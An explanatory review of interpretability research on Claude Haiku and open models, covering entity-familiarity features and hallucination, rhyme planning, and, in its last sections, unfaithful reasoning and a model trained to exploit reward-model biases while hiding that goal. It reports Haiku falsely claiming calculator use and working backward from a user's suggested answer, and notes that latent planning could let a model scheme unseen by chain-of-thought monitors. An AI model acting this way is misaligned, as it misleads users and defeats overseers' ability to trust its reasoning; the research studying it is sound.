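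If the features carried facts about Jordan, the model would probably answer "Basketball". Its answers are random instead, so the features seem to act more like a switch that permits an answer, and the content seems to come from the general push towards naming a sport.

The opposite experiment gave a less clear result. When the researchers inhibited the "known answer" features on the Jordan prompt, Haiku sometimes replied with words that suggest uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". These replies moved in the predicted direction, but they aren't apologies.

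Contrary to the account, activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt wasn't enough to make Haiku refuse. Perhaps the features for Jordan still suppressed "can't answer" strongly enough to prevent a refusal, or perhaps the connection from "unknown name" to "can't answer" matters less in Haiku than the graph implies. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Lindsey and colleagues also report that they had to push the features quite hard, relative to their activity on the original prompts, to get interesting effects. They take this as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism. This is a serious reservation, because a switch that the model normally uses should respond to the values it normally produces.

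### The paper that Karpathy didn't write

The researchers then studied a mistake that Haiku makes without any intervention. When asked to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku answers "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous deep learning paper that Karpathy didn't co-write.

The guess itself makes sense because Karpathy works on deep learning, but that doesn't explain why Haiku guessed at all. When asked the same thing about Josh Batson, who is less famous and co-wrote the Haiku paper, it apologised and said it couldn't confidently name a paper.

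The Batson graph resembles the Batkin one. Two "unknown name" features and the chat features activate "can't answer", and none of the "known answer" features is active. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, Haiku made up a paper for Batson too, and the effect grew as they activated the features more strongly.

On the Karpathy prompt, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan prompt are active, though more weakly. They inhibit the "unknown name" and "can't answer" groups of features. When the researchers substantially suppressed the "known answer" and "known entity" features, both of those groups became more active, and eventually Haiku refused to answer. The researchers think Haiku recognises Karpathy's name, and that this turns off its caution even though it doesn't know the particular fact.

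It may seem odd that weakly active features could be enough. A sum shows how this could happen. The numbers here are invented, and the "can't answer" feature in this example has a threshold of 2:

| Prompt | Input from chat features | Input from "unknown name" | Input from "known" features | Total | "Can't answer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | +4 | +3 | 0 | 7 | active |
| Jordan | +4 | 0 | −8 | −4 | inactive |
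| Karpathy | +4 | +1 | −4 | 1 | inactive |

The "known" features are half as strong for Karpathy as for Jordan, but they still bring the total below the threshold. In this picture, only the familiarity of the name matters, and nothing checks whether Haiku can recall a paper by Karpathy.

Lindsey and colleagues say the circuit could reflect a simple form of metacognition, meaning knowledge about one's own knowledge, or a plausible guess about what Haiku is likely to know, based on who is in the question. The Karpathy error favours the second explanation.

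The Karpathy explanation is based on one hallucination, one comparison and one set of interventions. It's a good hypothesis about errors that involve famous people, but the graphs can't show how many of Haiku's hallucinations arise this way.

### What Ferrando and colleagues had already found

Four months earlier, in *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found features for known and unknown entities. They used sparse autoencoders on Google's Gemma 2 models, at 2 and 9 billion parameters, and on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

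They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They dropped everything in between. Then, for each feature, they compared how often it was active on the last token of known and of unknown names. With $f_j$ as the share of names on which feature $j$ is active, the score for an "unknown" feature is

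$$s_j^{\text{unknown}} = f_j^{\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\text{known}}$$

They computed this separately for players, films, cities and songs, and chose the feature with the highest minimum score across the four. This favours features that work for any type of entity. The chosen feature in Gemma 2 2B is active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", while its counterpart for known entities is active on the real names.

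Adding the "unknown" feature to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B made it decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Adding the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but in one case it led the model to invent details about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

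The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had no chat training, but their features still affected refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues infer that fine-tuning reused an existing mechanism, which matches what Lindsey and colleagues proposed for harmful requests.

Ferrando and colleagues could show that raising a feature changed how often the model refused, but not which other features it worked through. The Haiku graphs showed how the features connect. By default, chat features push towards "can't answer" on every question, and inhibition can override that default. The graphs also linked this mechanism to an error the model makes without intervention.

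The earlier work by Ferrando and colleagues also found an effect on attention, which an attribution graph would miss because it holds attention fixed. They looked at the attention heads that move facts about an entity to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. These heads attend less to unknown names. Adding the "unknown" feature lowered their attention even to known names, and adding the "known" feature raised it. So in Gemma, familiarity seems to affect whether the model retrieves facts at all, as well as whether it declines to answer.

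### Does the switch work at its normal strength?

Ferrando and colleagues also added a vector along the feature's direction that was about twice the size of the whole residual stream. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested the same two features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, at values the model produces by itself.

They first reproduced the original result. On 400 questions about unknown entities, strong steering raised the refusal rate from 33% to 79%. Then they set the "unknown" feature to a value near the top of its natural range (the 95th percentile), only at the last token of the name. Refusals rose by 1.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 4.2). Setting the feature at the same token to the far higher value reached in the original steering raised refusals by 12 points.

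In a control test, setting a refusal direction (built with the difference-of-averages recipe) to its natural value raised refusals of instructions by 29 points on 100 prompts. The method can therefore detect an effect at normal strength when there is one.

Another experiment tested whether the "known" feature explains why the model answers questions more accurately when it gets a thing's common name. For example, the same computer game can be called "Battlefield Play4Free" or "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs, the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the whole residual stream from the common name to the rare one recovered 10.6 of those points, but copying only the "known" feature's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The helpful information is present at the copied token, but this one feature doesn't carry it.

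Their main test swaps natural values between matched questions. Let $c_0$ be a question about a known entity and $c_1$ a similar question about an unknown one, with $Z_0$ and $Z_1$ as the feature's values on each. Let $Y$ be 1 if the model declines to answer and 0 if it doesn't. The share of the behaviour that the feature's value can install is

$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[Y(c_0, Z_1) - Y(c_0, Z_0)\right]}{\Delta_{\text{nat}}}$$

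where $\Delta_{\text{nat}}$ is the natural gap in refusals between unknown and known entities. For Gemma the gap was 27.7 points. The "unknown" feature scored 0.12, so copying its natural value into a question about a known entity produced only about 3.4 extra points of refusal. A matching measure, $\rho_{\text{remove}}$, gives the share of the gap that disappears when the known entity's value replaces the unknown one's.

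| What was copied | Model | Share installed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unknown entity" feature | Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| "Known entity" feature | Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Known–unknown direction | Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Known–unknown direction | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |

None of the four effects for the two single features is statistically distinguishable from zero. The last two rows use a direction that Che and Li computed as the difference between the average activity on known and unknown names. These rows show better results, but in opposite ways. In Llama, adding the direction nearly reproduces the refusals, while removing it has little effect, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information or compensate for its loss.

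This is strong evidence against treating either of the two Gemma features as the switch. It bears less directly on Haiku, where Lindsey and colleagues intervened on groups of features, because a group may encode what a single feature doesn't. But they also needed unnaturally strong interventions. The obvious next experiment, which only Anthropic can run, is to copy the natural values of Haiku's "known" features from the Jordan prompt to the Batkin prompt and see whether the apology goes away.

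### Can familiarity predict a wrong answer?

A practical use of the account would be to flag answers that are likely to be false by reading the model's familiarity signal. Detecting invented names is fairly easy. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) used a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, to tell real entities from fabricated ones in four open models of 11 to 14 billion parameters. The probes scored between 0.859 and 0.934 on AUROC, the chance that a random fabricated entity gets a higher score than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5.

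Part of that success may come from spelling, since classifiers given only the characters of the name reached 0.786. More importantly, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* acknowledges that a model can register that an entity exists without having any usable facts about it. This seems to have happened with Karpathy.

Detectors also tend to miss errors of the Karpathy type. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates hallucinations that have little to do with the subject from those that come from a strong but misleading association with it. The link between a researcher and a famous paper in their field looks like an association of this kind. Models recall these misleading associations in much the same way as correct facts. In LLaMA models, detectors that read internal states scored only about 0.48 to 0.69 on these hallucinations, so at worst they did no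 better than chance.

Whether a model guesses depends on the type of fact as well as on how familiar the subject is. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four chat models about 15 types of fact, or relations, such as which instrument a musician plays. All the people and things in the questions were invented, so every subject was equally unknown. Some relations are close to linear, meaning that one fixed matrix can approximately turn the model's representation of a subject into its representation of the answer. The more linear the relation, the more often the models invented an answer instead of declining, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84.

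According to Lu and colleagues, this is because a linear relation lets the model easily produce an answer for any subject, even one it has never seen. In Haiku, the push towards naming a sport may matter as much as the "can't answer" features that oppose it. The Batkin graph contains both, but Lindsey and colleagues' explanation of hallucination concentrates on the "can't answer" features.

There is some evidence that models hold information about whether a particular answer will be right, beyond whether the name is familiar. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in the chat version of the older Gemma 2B that is active on text about undisclosed or uncertain things, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. On questions the model chose to answer, the feature's activity just before the answer separates correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.732, which is useful but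 leaves many errors undetected.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) likewise found two separate signals in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. One indicates whether the model will decline, and the other whether an attempted answer is correct. Results for a Qwen3 model fit a single refusal direction, but it refused so rarely that the tests had little power. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, Llama declined 62.9% of the time and Qwen 1.7%. Declining by default may therefore describe Haiku and some other chat models, but it is a poor description of a model that almost never declines.

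### Can anyone use the circuit to reduce hallucination?

Making a model refuse more often is useful only if it cuts false answers without losing too many true ones. Ferrando and colleagues' steering doesn't meet this standard, because adding the "unknown" feature could also make Gemma refuse a question about a famous basketball player.

A model can also detect that it doesn't know something without that affecting its answer. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) found a direction in a model's internal state that perfectly separates fake entities from real ones but lowers the scores of the words that begin a refusal. When the model was asked for the capital of "Norlandia", a country that doesn't exist, its internal state at layer 25 predicted the first piece of the country's name with about 99% probability. Deleting the detection signal left that prediction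 essentially unchanged.

Che and Li describe the closest thing to a direct test of the remedy, a replication by Vicentino (2026) on a Qwen model. Steering one feature at a time didn't improve the model's calibration, which is how well its confidence matches its accuracy. Switching off several features together made it hallucinate more.

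## Do models plan ahead, and has that finding held up in open models?

The graphs for refusals and invented facts explain words that Haiku writes immediately. Lindsey and colleagues also studied whether Haiku prepares for a word several tokens before writing it. They used rhyming poetry, where it's easy to tell which word matters and where it will come.

### Rabbit and habit

The prompt asks for a rhyming couplet and gives the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku's most likely second line is "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

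The last word has to rhyme and also make sense in the sentence. A model could improvise, writing the line word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end. Or it could plan, settling on a rhyme before it starts the line and then writing words that lead there. Lindsey and colleagues expected improvisation, with features for the rhyme and features for the meaning combining at the last moment to promote "rabbit".

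Tracing back from "rabbit" shows that many of the important features were active on the newline token, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Features on the word "it" activate features for rhyming with "eet" and "it" sounds. Those activate features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", which have positive edges to the features that promote "rabbit" at the end of the line.

To test this, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated a "green" feature found in another poem. They intervened at one token at a time and measured the effect on the final word. Only the intervention at the line break had any effect.

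The researchers then traced the word "like", which comes three words before "rabbit". The same "rabbit" features at the line break promote features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a line that ended with "a powerful habit" and dropped the comparison. This is the best evidence for planning in the study, because a rhyme chosen at the last moment can't affect a word that the model has already written.

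To see how far the effect extends, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Haiku normally wrote about "the peaceful night", but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Some of the results are strained, such as the line "who tried to be helpful and green" in a poem about a bot named Claude. One of the successes they show ends in "hare" after an injection of "rabbit", so the 70% may include lines that end in a related word.

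The 70% figure shows that Haiku can write towards a word the researchers placed at the line break, but not how often Haiku puts a word there itself. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the transcoder may have missed the features in the other poems, or that Haiku may not always plan.

### Why planning matters for safety

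Developers can monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that a model able to plan without writing anything down could scheme, meaning pursue secret goals, without this monitoring catching it. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, write that planning may also be necessary for reliable reasoning over many steps.

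Choosing "rabbit" a few words early is very different from scheming, but the couplet is a useful, simple example of a model working towards something it hasn't yet written. Haiku does something similar when it works backwards from an answer a user has suggested.

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. In forward planning, something inside the model represents a later word and causes the model to produce it. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that make the later one fit. Both conditions require causation because being able to predict a model's later words from its internal state isn't enough to show planning. A model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to predict many tokens ahead, but it doesn't need to plan.

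The second condition is harder to meet. Suppose a model represents "Austin" at the word "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin", and deleting that representation prevents the answer. That would be only forward planning, because the model would have written "is" anyway. In Haiku's couplet, the effect on "like" is the evidence for backward planning.

Five studies published between August 2025 and September 2026 looked for the same behaviour in open models. Their results vary a good deal.

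### The same couplet in a small model

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot line to the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. It replied with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes and makes sense.

They used a formal test to decide whether a sparse autoencoder feature counts as planning for a later word. First, the word must be among the tokens that the feature's output direction promotes most. Second, subtracting the feature at an earlier point in the text and letting the model rewrite from there must change the next token, change at least one token in between, and remove the planned word.

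The researchers ran this test for every word of the line leading up to "habit", and no feature passed. They then manually examined the circuit for "habit", which had about 26,000 active features. One group of features responds to sounds and another to compulsion, as in "had to grab". Features that promote "habit" affect the output only at the last word. The researchers' working hypothesis is that Gemma improvised, and that the sound and the theme combined late to select the rhyme. This is roughly what Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find in Haiku.

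The same model passed the test on some programming problems. In one, it had to sort a list by the second element of each entry, which Python indexes as 1. A feature promoting "1" was active several tokens earlier, when the model wrote a comma. Suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed. Across 60 problems that the chat model could solve, it sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, switching even from one token to the next.

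The test seems to produce false positives. In another problem, the feature credited with planning a "2" in a formula is in the first layer, on the word "find" near the start of the prompt. The model has done almost no processing at that point, so this looks more like a feature that happens to affect the output than like a plan. The test can also miss plans, because a feature fails at the first step if its output direction doesn't obviously promote the planned word. The couplet result is reasonable evidence that a small model can rhyme without planning, but it comes from only one poem.

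### Steering the rhyme in 23 models

In *What's the Plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues used the difference-of-averages method, which other researchers had applied to refusal, instead of transcoders. For example, they built a direction from "-ing" to "-ight" using 85 first lines for each rhyme, and multiplied it by 1.5.

Adding the result at a single token should make a model follow a line ending in "-ing" with one ending in "-ight". The test covered 23 open models, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, on 20 pairs of rhymes.

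Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. Steering at the line break, where Lindsey and colleagues found Haiku's plan, had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Llama 3.1 8B didn't show this effect, although it is almost the same size as Gemma 2 9B.

Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal and starts at 1 billion parameters. That conclusion depends on counting the last word of the first line as a place where the model can hold a plan. The model reads the sound it has to match from that same word, so changing its activity there is a bit like changing the prompt. A model that improvises would also produce a different rhyme if it looked back and found a different sound there.

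The evidence about the words leading up to the rhyme is more convincing. Gemma 2 9B followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards a rhyme in "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", which differs from the third word on, well before the rhyme.

Another test covered all the models. Each model was given second lines it had written, without the first line or the final word, and filled in the last word again. If a line leads naturally to its rhyme, the model should often choose a word with the same sound, even though nothing now prompts it to rhyme. Every model did this more often than chance. This is consistent with planning, but a model might also do fairly well by improvising, if it ends its lines wherever a rhyming word happens to fit.

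In Gemma 2 9B, the team traced the effect to two attention heads. Copying only these heads' output from a steered run into a normal one recovered 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four examples. The heads attend to both the last word and the line break. Gemma 3 27B could still rhyme and plan well when the team blocked attention to either token alone, but not when they blocked both. So even in the open models that most resemble Haiku, the line break isn't the only source of the rhyme.

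### Does planning grow with size?

Hanna and Ameisen's method is the closest to the original because they also used attribution graphs. Ameisen was a core contributor to the Haiku work as well. They studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using per-layer transcoders.

The first task was much easier. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should continue with "an", because the word after it is "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" more than 80% of the time when it was needed. The two smallest models always chose "a", and the ones in between improved steadily with size.

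In the 14-billion-parameter model's graph, features for accounting are active before the model writes the article "an", and they feed features that promote "an". Setting the planning features to zero reduced correct uses of "an". On examples where a model had failed, raising these features to five times their usual activity greatly improved its performance, including in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, while raising random features did not help.

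Planning features such as "accountant" affect the choice between "a" and "an" mostly through intermediate features that promote one or the other. When Hanna and Ameisen raised the planning features while holding all other features fixed, the effect became much weaker. This is good evidence of planning one word ahead, because it counts against the explanation that an "accountant" feature mainly promotes "an" directly, as a result of the two words often occurring together.

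The results for couplets were different. Hanna and Ameisen generated 985 first lines and traced up to 100 successful rhymes per model. In the larger models, the graphs show little preparation at the start of the second line. The models instead find the rhyme close to the end of that line, where "near end of line" features become active and cause the model to attend back to the end of the first line. Features for the rhyming sound then carry over and promote a word that fits.

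They then suppressed the original rhyme's features at the end of the first line, at minus three times their activity, and added another rhyme's features at seven times theirs. They chose both strengths by manual search. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. That is fairly good, since the largest model rhymes correctly only about 60% of the time without interference, so the forward condition holds.

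The backward condition, that the planned rhyme shapes the words before it, mostly doesn't hold. Steering the models toward a new rhyme changed the lines they wrote, but the new lines didn't lead to that rhyme any better than the old ones. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by removing the last word from both versions and having the steered model finish them. It produced the new rhyme about equally often from either. In a small minority of couplets, they did find features that prepare for short phrases, such as a "night" feature that is active before "in the night".

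They suggest that backward planning is hard to learn. In pretraining, the model always sees the correct text so far, even when its own prediction was wrong, so failing to prepare rarely hurts its later predictions. Training in which a model has to continue from its own output might create more pressure to plan. That is a plausible reason for a production model like Haiku to do better, but they didn't test it.

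### Information that the model doesn't use

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They compared two ways of looking for a plan at the line break.

The first was a linear probe, trained on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word from a model's internal state. The probes did much better at the line break than at the words that follow it, and this advantage was clearest in the largest model of each of the three families. On its own, this result would suggest that large models generally plan their rhymes at the line break.

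The second was activation patching, which means copying internal activity from one run of a model into another. They took pairs of first lines that differ only in the last word, such as "doom" and "dread". They ran the model on one line, replaced its activity at a single token with the activity from the other, and counted how often the second line switched to the other rhyme. Here are the results for four models when they replaced all layers at once, with 100 sampled lines in each cell:

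| Model | Switched after patching the last word | Switched after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 3 27B used the rhyme information at its line break. The other 13 models relied on the last word of the first line, no matter how well a probe could detect the rhyme at the line break. A likely reason is that the line break attends to the word just before it and picks up its sound, but nothing later uses that copy.

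In Gemma 3 27B, patching the last word at a single layer changes the rhyme up to around layer 30. After that, the effect drops sharply, and patching the line break changes the rhyme instead, with a peak of 63% (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). Five attention heads copy most of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. When Ma and Rui inserted only what those five heads would have copied from the changed word, 57% of the lines switched rhyme. Random sets of heads had no effect.

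All these results rest on five pairs of prompts. Ma and Rui also leave open whether Gemma 3 27B normally relies on the line break or only responds when someone patches it. The attention-blocking result of Maar and colleagues suggests that the model doesn't need the line break. The negative results are more reliable, because the same procedure easily changed the rhyme when applied at the last word. A steering experiment on the largest model in each family gave the same pattern.

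### Jacopin's three claims

The most detailed stress test is by an independent researcher, Éric Jacopin. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, splits the Haiku steering result into three claims:

- Steering changes the rhyme at only one position.
- That position is the line break before the line.
- Features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line.

The first claim could be true of a model that improvises, if the one position is right next to the rhyme. The Haiku result is evidence of planning because of the other two claims.

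Jacopin tested four open models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, in seven combinations with public cross-layer transcoders. He couldn't make attribution graphs with these transcoders on his hardware, so he searched all their features for ones that promote rhyming words. The prompts were four-line poems that stopped just before the final word. He suppressed the features for a poem's natural rhyme and added a feature for a different rhyme, repeating this at every token and at eight strengths from 0.5 to 100.

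The first claim held in all seven combinations. Jacopin also reanalysed 444 pairings of a poem with an alternative rhyme, which he had run at a fixed steering strength of 10. Steering had a detectable effect in 247 of them, meaning that steering at the best position raised the new word's probability to more than ten times the level typical of the other positions. In all 247, the best position was the final token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme. Steering at the line break had no detectable effect, and the new word's probability there never exceeded 3.3 times the typical level.

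He found that this pattern isn't specific to rhyme. Random features also had their largest effects at the final token, because changes there directly affect the choice of the next word. The real rhyme features differed only in being much stronger, raising the new word's probability to 0.48 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.85 in Llama 3.2 1B. Random features raised the probability of the words they promote to at most 0.003. In the five Qwen3 combinations, even the real features had effects too small to change what the model writes.

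The steering strength matters to anyone trying to repeat the work, because the best setting ranged from 1 to 25 depending on the combination. Jacopin notes that the Haiku paper gives no numerical strength for its steering experiment, so outsiders have to guess. Swapping a single injected feature raised one result from 3.5 to 33,860 times the baseline probability, though the word's probability was still below 1%.

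A model with only one word left to write has nothing to plan, so Jacopin cut the poems off at the line break before the fourth line, steered there, and let the models write the whole line. The models wrote 8,640 lines this way, some of them without steering. In Gemma 2 2B, steering made the injected word the first word of the line in 703 of 720 cases. In a typical result, "Around the town, she went about," the injected word was "around", and the line still ends on the poem's original rhyme.

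With steering, 38 of 720 lines ended in the injected rhyme group, compared with 21 without steering. But a line that opens with an injected word such as "around" may repeat it at the end. When Jacopin counted only lines that didn't contain the injected word, 0 ended in the rhyme group with steering and 17 without. He made this count after seeing the data and reports it as exploratory.

In the last experiment, Jacopin replaced Gemma 2 2B's entire state at the line break, in every layer, with the state from another poem, instead of intervening on features. The two poems in each pair were identical through the third line except for its final word, which set a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the patch, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.12). The test could have detected a change in 1.4% of lines.

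Several checks support this null result. The two states at the line break differed, so the patch did change the model's state. It also affected the text slightly, as the new line opened with the other poem's final word 33 times, compared with 4 at baseline. Copying a poem's own state back into it changed nothing. The patch did not change the rhyming word itself, so a model that looks back at that word would keep rhyming as before, which is what Ma and Rui found in most models.

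Jacopin acknowledges that his models are small, that he found his features without attribution graphs, and that the patching test covers only Gemma 2 2B, because Llama rhymed too rarely on those poems. The rhyme features he suppressed were also inactive at the position where steering worked, so he never tested the effect of suppressing an active plan. An earlier version of the paper concluded that the models improvise. After reviewers objected, he revised this to say that he hadn't recovered the planning result, and that it may apply only to models above some size.

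### Why do the results disagree?

Most of these researchers favour model size as the explanation. Planning one word ahead clearly improved with size in Qwen-3, and Jacopin estimates that his models are a hundred to a thousand times smaller than Haiku. But size can't explain all the results. Llama 3.1 70B doesn't use its line break, while the smaller Gemma 3 27B does. Gemma 2 9B responds to steering at the line break, while the larger Gemma 3 12B showed no effect of patching there. Something about the architecture or training of particular models must also matter, and nobody has identified it.

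Transcoder quality explains some of the variation in Jacopin's steering results, where the effects differed by more than six orders of magnitude between transcoders. It can't explain why the line break has no effect in most models, because patching doesn't use a transcoder and gives the same result.

Objections to how features were found apply more strongly to Jacopin's steering than to the other work, because searching for features that promote a word tends to find ones that act just before the model writes it. But Hanna and Ameisen started from attribution graphs, as Lindsey and colleagues did, and still found that Qwen-3 mostly looks up its rhymes late.

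The evidence that Haiku planned the carrot couplet is still good, though the original claim may be weaker than it first appeared. Jacopin's results arguably make that evidence more impressive. In his small models, a word injected at the line break came out immediately, whereas in Haiku it appeared at the end of a line that led up to it. Simply making the word more likely as the next token wouldn't produce such a line.

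The broader claims are less certain. Haiku's planned-word features turned up in only about half the poems. In the steering test, those features worked only at the line break, but other positions may matter too. Haiku may also look back at the last word of the first line, as Gemma 3 27B can, and the published experiments don't rule this out. Most likely, Haiku sometimes plans its rhymes at the line break, a few open models can use the same position, and most open models rhyme well without using it.

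### What outsiders can check

Anthropic has published interactive versions of the Haiku graphs, so anyone can inspect the features and edges behind the couplet. Outsiders don't have the weights or the transcoder, so they can't rerun the interventions, try other intervention strengths or find out which poems lacked planned-word features. Collecting more of Haiku's couplets would show how well it rhymes, but not when it selects the rhyme word.

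Outside researchers can test whether attribution graphs find a plan in a model where other methods have found evidence of one. Gemma 3 27B is the natural candidate because it has public per-layer transcoders and patching has already located the layers and heads involved, but none of the five studies made attribution graphs for it. Features for particular words at the line break would support the Haiku account. If the graphs showed only features for a sound, the model would be representing the rhyme without having chosen a word.

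Anthropic could check the main claim without relying on its transcoder by copying Haiku's activity at the line break from one couplet into another with a different rhyme and counting how often the second line changes. It could then repeat the test using Haiku's activity at the last word of the first line.

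## Can the graphs expose reasoning or goals that a model hides?

Reading a model's reasoning is a useful safeguard only if the model reaches its answers in the way it describes. Researchers call the steps a model writes before its answer a chain of thought, and they call it faithful if those steps produced the answer. Earlier studies had found unfaithful reasoning by editing a prompt and seeing the answer change while the chain of thought never mentioned the edit. Lindsey and colleagues tried to distinguish faithful from unfaithful reasoning by looking inside Haiku, one prompt at a time.

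### Three arithmetic problems

In the faithful case, Haiku has to find the square root of 0.64 as a step in a longer answer. The graph shows that it does this by computing the square root of 64, which matches what it writes.

The other two problems need the cosine of 23423, which Haiku can't compute directly. In one, Haiku writes that it used a calculator, though it has no access to one. The graph contains no sign of a real calculation, so Haiku seems to have guessed. The researchers call this "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making a claim without regard for whether it's true. They can't rule out a calculation that the graph doesn't show. Haiku might, for example, favour some digits because the cosine of a random angle is most often close to 1 or −1.

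In the last problem, Haiku has to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user says they worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku writes that the cosine is 0.8 and multiplies it by 5 to get 4. Nothing in this reply looks suspicious. If the angle is in radians, the true cosine is about 0.755, so 0.8 is a fair approximation.

The graph shows the calculation running backward from the user's answer. Features for the "4" in the user's message combine with features for "5" and for dividing by 5. Together they activate a group of features that represents 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, which promotes "8" as the next digit. Haiku picked the cosine that would lead to the user's answer, which the researchers call motivated reasoning.

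### Changing the user's answer

When the researchers suppressed any group in this circuit, the groups that depend on it became less active. Suppressing the "4 ÷ 5" group, or the features that promote "8", made Haiku less likely to begin its reply with "8". Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or division by 5 moved Haiku's answer away from 0.8.

The square-root and cosine prompts both include an answer suggested by the user, which the researchers varied. On the cosine prompt, Haiku's chain of thought consistently ended at the suggested number. On the square-root prompt, Haiku sometimes second-guessed itself but always ended at the correct answer.

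The most convincing evidence in the comparison doesn't require a graph. A developer who suspected Haiku of copying users' answers could change those answers and see whether Haiku's changed too. The graph also shows that Haiku divided the user's answer by 5, which the researchers could see from a single reply, before they had varied anything.

The graph doesn't show why Haiku used the suggestion. The researchers guess that features for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or for using hints might be involved. But Haiku takes the "4" from the user's message through attention, and the graph doesn't trace what causes Haiku to attend to it. The graph therefore leaves out what a developer would probably most want to fix. Other research has made unfaithful reasoning less likely by splitting a question into simpler parts, so perhaps Haiku falls back on the user's answer when a step is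 too hard for it. That would explain why it ignored the suggestion when it could compute the square root.

Lindsey and colleagues also say that the examples are somewhat artificial and that they had a clear guess about what they would find. They don't know whether unfaithful reasoning has a common internal signature that a program could look for. Without one, somebody has to suspect a particular reply, make its graph and interpret it.

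### A model that learned to please its scorer

In the cosine example, the model hides one step in one reply. A model could also hide a goal that affects many of its replies. To practise looking for such a goal, researchers need a model they know has one, so a team at Anthropic built such a model.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Claude to exploit the biases of reward models. A reward model scores another model's replies during training, in place of human judges. If it gives long answers high scores, for example, the model in training can score well by writing at length instead of being helpful.

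Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later rebuilt the model, and their paper *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025) describes how the original team trained it. The team first trained it on made-up documents about 52 invented biases of reward models, such as preferring recipes that include chocolate, poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself, and replies about law that encourage the user to call 9-1-1. The team then trained the model to act on most of these biases, but held a few back as a test.

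The researchers also trained the model to hide this by penalising replies that mentioned the biases. One of the invented biases is that reward models give extremely low scores to replies admitting that flawed training might affect a model's behaviour, so keeping the goal secret is one way of pursuing it.

As training went on, the model became more likely to act on the biases the team had held back, and on new ones that appeared only in the prompt. This suggests that it had learned a general strategy of pleasing reward models, because a model that had only learned separate habits wouldn't extend them to other biases.

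### What the graphs found inside it

Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on this model. They used only pretraining data, which included the invented documents but no chats. One feature activates almost exclusively on text about the invented biases and the fictional Oxford study that supposedly discovered them.

They then formatted 100 short questions and statements as chats. The feature was active on all 100. When they removed the chat format, it was active on only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, which is related to one of the biases. They found five more features that seemed related to the biases. These were active on 19% to 100% of the chats and on at most 3% of the versions without the chat format.

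This surprised the researchers, who had expected these features to activate only where a bias was relevant. In the graphs, features for the chat format activate them directly, much as chat features in the ordinary Haiku activate the "can't answer" features. The researchers think fine-tuning most likely linked the idea of reward-model biases to the assistant role.

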